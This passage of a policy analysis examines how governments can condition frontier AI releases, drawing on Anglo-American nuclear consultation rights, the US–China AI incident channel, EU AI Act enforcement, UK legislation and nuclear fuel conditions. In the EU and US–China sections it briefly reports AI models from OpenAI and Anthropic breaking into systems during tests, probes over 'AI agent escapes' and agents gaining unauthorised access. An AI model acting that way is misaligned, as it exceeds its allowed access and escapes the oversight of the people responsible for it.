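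The comparison is rough because the cases differ in many other ways. Anthropic's leaders had strong convictions about the terms they refused, and most biologists in 1976 shared the worries behind the guidelines. The companies that followed NIH's rules without its money don't fit the pattern at all, and they probably complied because of the prospect of legislation.

Frontier labs now have so many customers and investors that an ordinary grant or contract gives a government little influence over their release decisions. A government would have more influence if it funded a young developer with one main backer, or an established lab that badly needed its next round of funding. In either case, the government would have to write any condition on release into the agreement before it paid.

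## Consultation rights between allies: the nuclear record

Governments can attach conditions to knowledge as well as money. In 1943, Britain pooled its atomic research with the United States in return for a written veto over the use of the bomb. It lost the veto less than five years later. Afterwards, Britain and other NATO members relied mostly on consultation rights, which carried no veto. Many of the official papers are now public.

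### The veto of 1943

Britain began with the stronger programme. By the summer of 1941 its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and their reports helped persuade Washington to take the idea seriously. American officials then proposed a joint project, but the British had doubts about American security and did not take up the offer.

A year later the Americans had overtaken the British. Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on research and development, compared with £8.75 million for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that it had to bargain quickly. In December President Roosevelt restricted what Americans could share. British officials worked out that building their own bomb during the war would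 take some 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and a reactor that might take five years to build. In the bargaining model, Britain had a very poor outside option.

The Americans needed a deal less than the British did, but James Conant, one of the scientists running the American project, thought a few British specialists would be useful enough to justify sharing secrets with them. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. In return for American cooperation, Churchill gave up any claim to the postwar industrial benefits of atomic energy, except what the US president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work from Washington.

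The consent clause is a single sentence that sets no procedure for requesting consent, no deadline for answering and no penalty for going ahead without an answer. It is still a veto, the strongest kind of consultation right.

British scientists soon moved to the United States. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Four members of his team ran research groups there. Other British scientists worked on separating uranium in New York and California. Their knowledge was one of Britain's main contributions, and Britain could not take it back once the Americans had learned it.

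### Consent to the bombing of Japan

On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, the Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the members that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman at their coming conference in Berlin. The committee took note of the agreement. The published extract records no British questions about targets, timing or a warning to the Japanese.

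American officials took the clause seriously enough to get a written answer. But the episode is weak evidence that the veto had any force, because Britain was also at war with Japan and had little reason to refuse. By then the United States had the aircraft and airfields it needed, and its bomb was nearly ready. If Britain had objected, the Americans could have gone ahead, though this would have caused a quarrel with an ally that depended on them.

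### How Britain lost the veto

The two governments began to disagree about atomic cooperation soon after the war. In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. Attlee thought Britain was entitled to American help with its planned plutonium reactors because it had given up its own atomic work during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could make it public.

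The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information with foreigners, including allies. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, so most could not consider whether the Act broke Roosevelt's promises to Britain. The Act left the consent clause in place but ended much of the cooperation Britain had expected to accompany it.

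Leading senators wanted to end the veto when they learned of it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a meeting in November 1947 at which Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper that he planned to end it. Lovett said the British had wanted the clause partly because an American atomic attack in Europe would expose them to reprisals. Vandenberg said he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, if Lovett's talks failed.

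Britain had uranium that the Americans wanted. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally. Britain had no immediate use for most of its half, and by late 1947 it had stockpiled more than 3,000 tons while the American programme was running short. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any of it. Midway through the talks they went home to consult their superiors, and they returned willing to release most of it. Lovett attributed the change to frank talk about Western security. He did not mention aid, so it is unclear whether Vandenberg's threat played a part.

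The resulting deal of 7 January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, ended the British veto. The United States would get all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of the British stockpile. Britain got information exchanges in nine areas, on terms that Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor". Britain had given up both its written right and the material it could have used to defend that right. This may have been a reasonable trade for a country that was short of money, wanted atomic knowledge and could not have enforced the veto anyway, but these American papers do not record how the British cabinet valued it.

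### A promise that lasted a day

In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman's answers at a press conference gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. Attlee travelled to Washington. An American position paper for the talks predicted that he would want consultation and probably a veto, and it advised against any commitment that restricted the United States.

Truman went further than the paper advised. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that the president told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

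The next day Truman left the meeting to discuss the wording of the public communiqué with his advisers. Lovett, by then at the Department of Defense, reminded them how strongly senators had objected to the old consent clause. They settled on two sentences saying that Truman hoped the world would never need the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation. Attlee accepted them. When officials later compared minutes, the Americans found the original promise in the British record and asked the British to remove it. The British kept it in their own files but deleted it from the copy they exchanged.

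In about 24 hours, Britain's right to be consulted had shrunk to a right to be informed. Truman may have meant what he said on the first day, but his officials recognised only the communiqué. One told the British embassy that the American position was what the text contained, "no more and no less".

### Bases in Britain and guidelines for NATO

Britain got firmer terms for American bases on its own territory. American bombers had been using British airfields since 1948, and ministers feared that the Soviet Union would strike back at Britain. In October 1951 the two governments agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time. Truman and Churchill reaffirmed this in a communiqué in January 1952.

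The reference to circumstances would let a president argue that there had been no time to ask, even though the words "joint decision" sound like a veto. Each government could describe the understanding as suited it at home, which probably made agreement easier. In 1958 officials added a procedure for the president and prime minister to reach the decision. The understanding did not cover American weapons based elsewhere.

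At a NATO meeting in Athens in May 1962, the United States and Britain gave other allies a more general promise to consult them before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances permitted. The Athens guidelines varied the promise according to the kind of attack. There would be hardly any chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack, but there would probably be time after an all-out conventional attack. In a smaller conflict, where nuclear use was least likely, members could expect a discussion in NATO's council first.

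In December 1966 NATO also created the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers could regularly discuss American nuclear weapons and draft guidance on their use. West Germany particularly wanted a say, because it had agreed not to make nuclear weapons and would have been the main battlefield in a European war. The US president still made the final decision on whether to use American weapons.

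| Arrangement | Highest right it gave the ally | How the United States could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | To veto | No exception in the text, but no means of enforcement either |
| Truman's spoken promise, 7 December 1950 | To be heard | Nothing in an agreed text |
| Communiqué, 8 December 1950 | To be told | It expressed only a wish |
| Bases understanding, 1951–52 | To veto, on the British reading | By citing the circumstances, or using bases elsewhere |
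| Athens guidelines, 1962 | To be heard | By citing a lack of time or the circumstances |

### The crises of 1962 and 1973

Five months after the Athens meeting, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade on 22 October. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, heard the day before. President de Gaulle of France heard on the 22nd from an American envoy, who admitted he had come to inform him, not consult him. Kennedy had several days, so lack of time can't fully explain why he told them so late. He also wanted to prevent a leak that would warn the Soviet Union.

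Once the Cuban missile crisis was public, Kennedy often spoke to Macmillan by telephone, but he made the important decisions in Washington. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thor nuclear missiles in Britain as part of a settlement, but Kennedy did not take up the offer. On 27 October Kennedy's brother Robert secretly assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Americans hid this bargain from the Turkish government, although Turkey was a NATO member.

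In October 1973 the allies had even less chance to be heard. Late on the 24th, during the Arab–Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone and send forces to the Middle East. Within hours, a small group of White House officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including those at bases in Europe. The British ambassador learned of the alert during the night, and NATO's council learned of it later, after the orders had gone out. Several European governments complained.

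Neither the blockade nor the alert strictly broke the Athens promise, which concerned the use of nuclear weapons. But either could have led to the war in which the allies expected to be consulted. A consultation right that covered only a model's public release would leave a similar gap, because it would not apply to the lab's internal use of the model.

### Why the rights were fragile

Because the first veto was secret, Roosevelt could promise it without persuading the Senate, but Congress then felt no duty to protect it, which made it easy to lose. According to a State Department telegram (1947), in May 1947, almost a year after the Atomic Energy Act, Congress's atomic committee heard testimony about secret agreements to buy Belgian uranium. The deal that ended the veto also avoided a Senate vote, because Lovett's lawyers advised that a modus vivendi was too informal to need one.

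Britain's parliament was no better informed. In October 1949 an MP asked what agreements existed on the atomic bomb, and Hansard (1949) records a minister's reply that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements". The reply was accurate by then, but it did not mention that Britain had held a veto and surrendered it. The treaty record for UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists the Quebec text as a government paper of 1954, eleven years after its signature. Ministers had not told MPs about the veto, so MPs could hardly have defended it.

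Agreements between leaders also weakened when one of them left office. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

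Time pressure was a serious obstacle to consultation in 1973, but less so in 1962 and hardly at all in 1947. It matters most when an ally's right depends on somebody remembering to call. A right works better if the other side physically cannot act without the ally's help. In October 1973, European governments could not prevent the American alert, but most kept the American airlift to Israel off their bases. Portugal let the aircraft refuel in the Azores. In 1986 President Reagan asked for Margaret Thatcher's agreement before sending bombers from British bases to attack Libya, and she questioned him about the targets before giving it. Conditions on nuclear exports rely on similar control, since a supplier can stop the next delivery of fuel.

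Britain's uranium could have given it such control after the war, but it gave up most of the stockpile in the deal that ended the veto. Its scientific knowledge had lost bargaining value earlier, as Anderson had predicted. A testing institute that teaches a lab everything it knows could lose bargaining power in the same way, although new models keep creating new questions for it to answer.

### The case for regular consultation

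Crises may be a poor test of the value of consultation. A president with only hours to act will rely on existing plans, so allies who helped to write those plans have some influence even if nobody calls them during the crisis. In 1969 the Nuclear Planning Group produced guidelines for NATO's first use of tactical nuclear weapons, based on work led by the British and West German defence ministers. NATO also agreed to give special weight to the views of any member on or from whose territory it would use the weapons.

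The history of NATO's doctrine provides stronger evidence. At Athens, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the allies to rely more on conventional forces so that they could delay using nuclear weapons. Many Europeans feared that this would make a conventional war on their territory more likely, and the allies argued about it for five years. Flexible response, the strategy NATO adopted in 1967, was deliberately vague about when the alliance would use nuclear weapons. The United States would probably have chosen clearer wording if it had written the strategy alone.

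This is a persuasive case that consultation affected policy. It is less clear that consultation would have affected a decision to use the bomb, since no president ever had to choose whether to follow the guidelines. The allies also had leverage as well as good arguments, because American plans depended on European troops and territory.

If the same holds for AI, a partner state may gain more from helping a lab design its tests and safeguards over many months than from a phone call just before a launch. UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards resembled the planning group's in this respect.

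### States and companies

The comparison's biggest weakness is that these were states bargaining with other states. No foreign government could order Truman to break his promise to Attlee, but a lab that promises to consult Britain is subject to American law. In September 2026, the US government asked labs to hold back models that UK AISI expected to test. In some ways, though, a lab is easier to influence than a president, because it can lose foreign customers and a court may be able to enforce its contracts.

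Model releases also differ from nuclear use in how often they happen and how much time there is to consult. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the later consultation rights have never been used for the decision they were written for. Labs release models several times a year, which gives a partner state repeated chances to find out whether a lab keeps its promises and to respond if it does not. A lab also usually prepares a release over weeks or months, so it would have trouble claiming, as American officials could in 1973, that it had only a few hours.

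### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are trying to set up something closer to the nuclear hotlines that rivals use in a crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the effort to a meeting near San Francisco three years earlier, where President Xi Jinping appeared to support an emergency channel for AI. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, while the Chinese treated the danger as almost theoretical and raised American export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought the Chinese saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

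The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. In September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their official statements use different names for the technology, but both promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

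The governments still had to decide what counted as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country.

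The political scientist Christopher LaRoche argued for a hotline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The nuclear precedent seems to fit this problem better than release decisions, because both governments have an interest in preventing a war by mistake.

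VOA reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention any progress on the incident channel, but says the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

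The arrangement also depends heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Technical staff with a written procedure could keep the channel open under the leaders' successors. Even then, each government would have only a right to be told about incidents, with no say over what the other country's labs release.

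## Conformity with treaties and foreign law as a condition

A government that regulates what companies may sell on its territory can set conditions for a lab without negotiating with it. The lab then has to conform or lose the market. Suppliers and investors can apply similar pressure. A country may refuse to export nuclear fuel to a buyer that rejects international inspections, and a pension fund may refuse to hold shares in a company whose weapons a treaty bans. For frontier labs, market access has mattered most so far, and the EU has made the most use of it.

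### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training material, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the EU AI Office, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission counts chemical and biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation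 among the risks.

The Act lets a lab release a model without prior approval. The Commission has the right to be told and to test models, and it can take a model off the market after release.

### The Code of Practice

The Act is not detailed enough for a lab to know what counts as an adequate risk assessment, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the missing detail. Slaughter and May's *ai act deadline missed as eu gpai code delayed until august* describes the code as voluntary and written by independent experts. The experts missed their 2 May 2025 deadline, and the code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

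The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice bears most directly on release decisions. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and releases a model only if it judges the risk to be within those limits. It normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by launch, and in most cases it must also let independent evaluators examine the model. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

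The lab still makes the judgement, as it does under its own framework, but an EU regulator now receives the lab's reasoning and can dispute it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission's August 2026 list of more than 180 signatories is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

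Most labs gave up little by signing the EU's code. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and the code drew on practices of that kind. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the EU changed what they do.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 it still relied on labs to volunteer access, and it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

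| Power | When the Commission may use it | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies | Requests since late August |
| Evaluate a model, with access to the model and if necessary its source code | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Require a lab to reduce a risk | When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern | None |
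| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; in extreme cases, according to a spokesman | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access | None |

Two days before the powers began, the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office, and it opened a whistleblower channel (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies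 that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models during the summer's tests, and whether any of the victims were in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company had received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

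In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined a lab under these rules or ordered one to change a model.

The maximum fine is three per cent of a year's revenue, or about eleven days' worth. For Anthropic, whose 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, it would have been $138 million. A lab could decide that paying the fine would cost less than delaying a release by several weeks. Losing the whole European market would cost far more, so the Commission's leverage probably comes mostly from its power to withdraw a model.

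The Commission might use that power against a popular American product even while President Trump is accusing it of targeting American companies, though a lab may doubt it. The Commission has punished large American companies before. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google stopped favouring its own services in how it displays search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would make it less dependent on the labs' accounts of what their models can do.

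### Products that labs delayed, changed or withheld

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than they reached the United States, or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

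The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The usual obstacle was data-protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the 68. This is weak evidence about the Act's future effect, however, since the duties applied during only the last ten months of the data and nobody could yet enforce them. The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator.

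In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later after making several changes. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard when the Irish regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there the following month. Meta withheld the image-handling versions of its Llama models from people and companies based in the EU. It released them elsewhere with open weights and wrote the exclusion into the licence.

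The Italian case is the strongest evidence of influence of these cases, because OpenAI had already launched the product and is unlikely to have withdrawn it otherwise. However, the regulator was concerned with privacy and children's access, not with whether the model was dangerous. No lab is publicly known to have delayed a model in Europe because of poor results in the AI Act's risk assessment.

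### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for companies' practice of applying EU rules worldwide even though no law outside Europe requires it. She argues that a company that can't afford to lose the European market must meet the EU's standard there, and will meet it everywhere else too if running two versions would cost more.

Suppose European sales are worth 100 to a lab, and following a European rule worldwide would cost 40. If a separate European version would cost 60, the lab follows the rule everywhere. If the separate version would cost only 20, Europeans get their own version and nothing changes for anybody else. If both options cost more than 100, the lab leaves Europe.

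Some rules make it easier than others for a lab to offer a separate version in one market. A lab trains a model once and usually sells the same model everywhere, so it has little reason to run a dangerous-capability test for Europeans alone. If it fixes a weakness found in the test, it would gain nothing by leaving that weakness in the American version. Features, filters and sign-up pages are much easier to vary by country.

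OpenAI responded to an Italian order in 2023 by making some changes worldwide and others only in Europe or Italy. It gave all users a setting to keep their conversations out of training, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and required only Italian users to pass a new age check. The worldwide setting may have been in preparation before the order, so it may not be an example of the Brussels effect, in which companies apply European rules worldwide. Meta's licence for Llama is a clear case of different treatment by region.

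The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes several possible outcomes. In one, open-weight developers gradually adopt responsible release practices under pressure to keep their reputation and access to markets, and Europe would shape those practices through "trade leverage" and the size of its market. This outcome seems least likely for developers that give their models away, because they have few European sales to lose and Europeans can often download the weights from somewhere else.

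The claim that EU rules spread beyond the EU is plausible for testing and incident reporting, but mostly wrong for rules about data and product features. Even for testing, it is hard to attribute the labs' practices to EU law. The labs' frameworks came before the EU's code of practice, and California passed a law with similar duties in 2025, so a lab might keep the same practices if the EU repealed its law.

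### Britain moves towards legislation

Britain deliberately took a different approach, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the United States'. Britain relied on voluntary memoranda with the labs and left regulation to each industry's existing regulators.

In 2026 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill became the main means of changing this. The bill covers essential services such as energy, water and health, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. It applies to companies that provide the relevant services in Britain even if they are established abroad, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A UK government factsheet says regulators will also be able to designate "critical suppliers" and impose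 security duties on them. If hospitals or power companies come to rely on one lab's model, a regulator might designate the lab.

In August the UK government proposed a power to direct essential services to phase out a risky vendor's products or stop buying them (ITPro, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Ministers were thinking of suppliers linked to hostile states. The method would also suit a dispute with a foreign lab, because the government would be directing British customers, over whom it has clear authority. In September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

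The government tabled its amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as much broader. She says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. She objects that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine them.

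Both descriptions may be fair, since a broad power can have a modest purpose. How far the power reaches in practice will depend on secondary legislation, and the government has promised to consult industry on that legislation. 10 Downing Street was still promising on 1 December to pass the bill, so no lab had yet had to comply with it.

Members of both houses wanted to go further. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a May amendment, supported by 11 MPs, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in September. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, but the government rejected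 the idea.

A British emergency switch would have little effect on most frontier models, because they run largely on servers abroad. Ministers could cut off British users, but the models would keep working elsewhere. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson raised a related problem in March, when peers voted to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. Lord Hanson said the new offences would apply only to companies based in Britain, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

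### Guardrails for Growth

The most complete proposal came in November 2026 from the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, the report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no limits on internal deployment and no protection for whistleblowers.

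The proposed regulator could delay or prohibit a release, which would put Britain at the top of the ladder of rights. It could also pause high-risk training, and labs would have to resubmit a model for assessment whenever its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should bear, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. Separating the testers from the enforcer would partly address the worry, drawn from Aghion and Tirole's model, that labs confide less in anyone who can overrule them, though labs would still know that the regulator ends up with the evidence.

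A select committee can only make recommendations. The bill would also need a way to reach a company that has few staff or assets in Britain, most obviously by excluding its products from the British market. That market is much smaller than the EU's. Under the bargaining model, Britain could therefore get labs to accept minor conditions, such as giving testers access, more easily than a long delay.

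### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham told the UN in September that he would use the presidency to seek common principles and standards for transparency and access. He modelled this on the small working groups the G20 used to respond to the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On 30 November he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where the leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027.

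The compact would have four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. UK AISI planned to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's Miami summit in December 2026.

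These principles would give governments the right to be informed and to have independent experts run tests. Burnham has not proposed letting any country delay another country's model or penalizing anyone who breaks the principles, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. For the compact to work as a condition, governments would have to write its standards into their own laws or purchasing rules. A lab would then face the same demand in many markets, and refusing it would leave the lab much worse off than refusing a demand from Britain alone.

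That would require American and Chinese support. When The Economist asked whether Britain could bring the two countries together on supervising AI, Burnham replied that it "feels challenging" (quoted in Hornung, *Burnham*). The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months and to assess the options for a binding convention. It also warned them not to let the pursuit of an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

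### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

Governments that join the convention must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They have to assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights are violated through those activities, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate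 measures" that serve the same purpose.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries governments about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July attack on Hugging Face might have fallen under that exception, but a government would first have had to decide that a break-in at a software company interfered with human rights.

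The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. By mid-2025, 15 states and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it. More ratifications would not make it a means of pressuring labs, because it does not bar parties from buying from companies in countries that haven't joined. If a government breaks it, a conference of the other parties can discuss the breach but cannot impose a penalty. A treaty can influence outsiders when its members control something the outsiders need, as the history of nuclear supply shows.

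### Nuclear fuel with conditions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect its use. India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978.

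American agreements went further, often giving the United States a right of consent over the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. Under the 1968 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two governments had to jointly determine that inspectors could effectively safeguard a reprocessing plant before American-supplied fuel went into it.

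Japan had nearly finished a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, when President Carter announced in April 1977 that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home. He wanted other countries to hold back too. Japan had few energy resources and saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imports. It had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before and accepted inspections. Its officials complained of discrimination because the United States had a right of consent over reprocessing in Japan but no similar right in West Germany.

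American negotiators first looked for ways to alter the plant so that it would never produce pure plutonium, but this would have meant a long delay and expensive reconstruction. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned Carter about the damage to the alliance. In September the two governments compromised. Japan could run the plant as designed for two years and process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel. In return, it postponed a linked plant for converting plutonium, agreed to study methods that kept plutonium mixed with uranium, and helped the IAEA test better monitoring. Operations with spent fuel began later that month.

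Both sides had leverage, which explains the result. Japan got almost all its enriched uranium from the United States and could not quickly replace it, so it could not ignore the consent clause. But if Washington had carried out its threat, it would have hurt a close ally that had followed the rules. The veto did not stop the plant, but it changed Japanese practice. The conversion plant that Japan opened in 1983 mixed the plutonium with uranium. In 1988 a new agreement replaced case-by-case approval with long-term advance consent.

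A buyer with a better alternative can refuse a supplier's conditions, as India did. The United States had promised fuel for the Tarapur nuclear power station near Mumbai, but a 1978 American law required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India never accepted this condition, and France took over the supply in 1982 with American agreement.

A lab that depends on foreign chips is in a position like Japan's, except that chips keep working after delivery, while a reactor regularly needs new fuel. Inspectors would also find copies of a model's weights harder to count than fuel rods, because a lab can copy the weights in a moment without leaving a physical trace. The nuclear method would work better if a government attached conditions to a continuing service, such as electricity or maintenance for a data centre. Statistical work on nonproliferation sanctions can test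 how typical these two disputes were.

### Textron and the ban on cluster munitions

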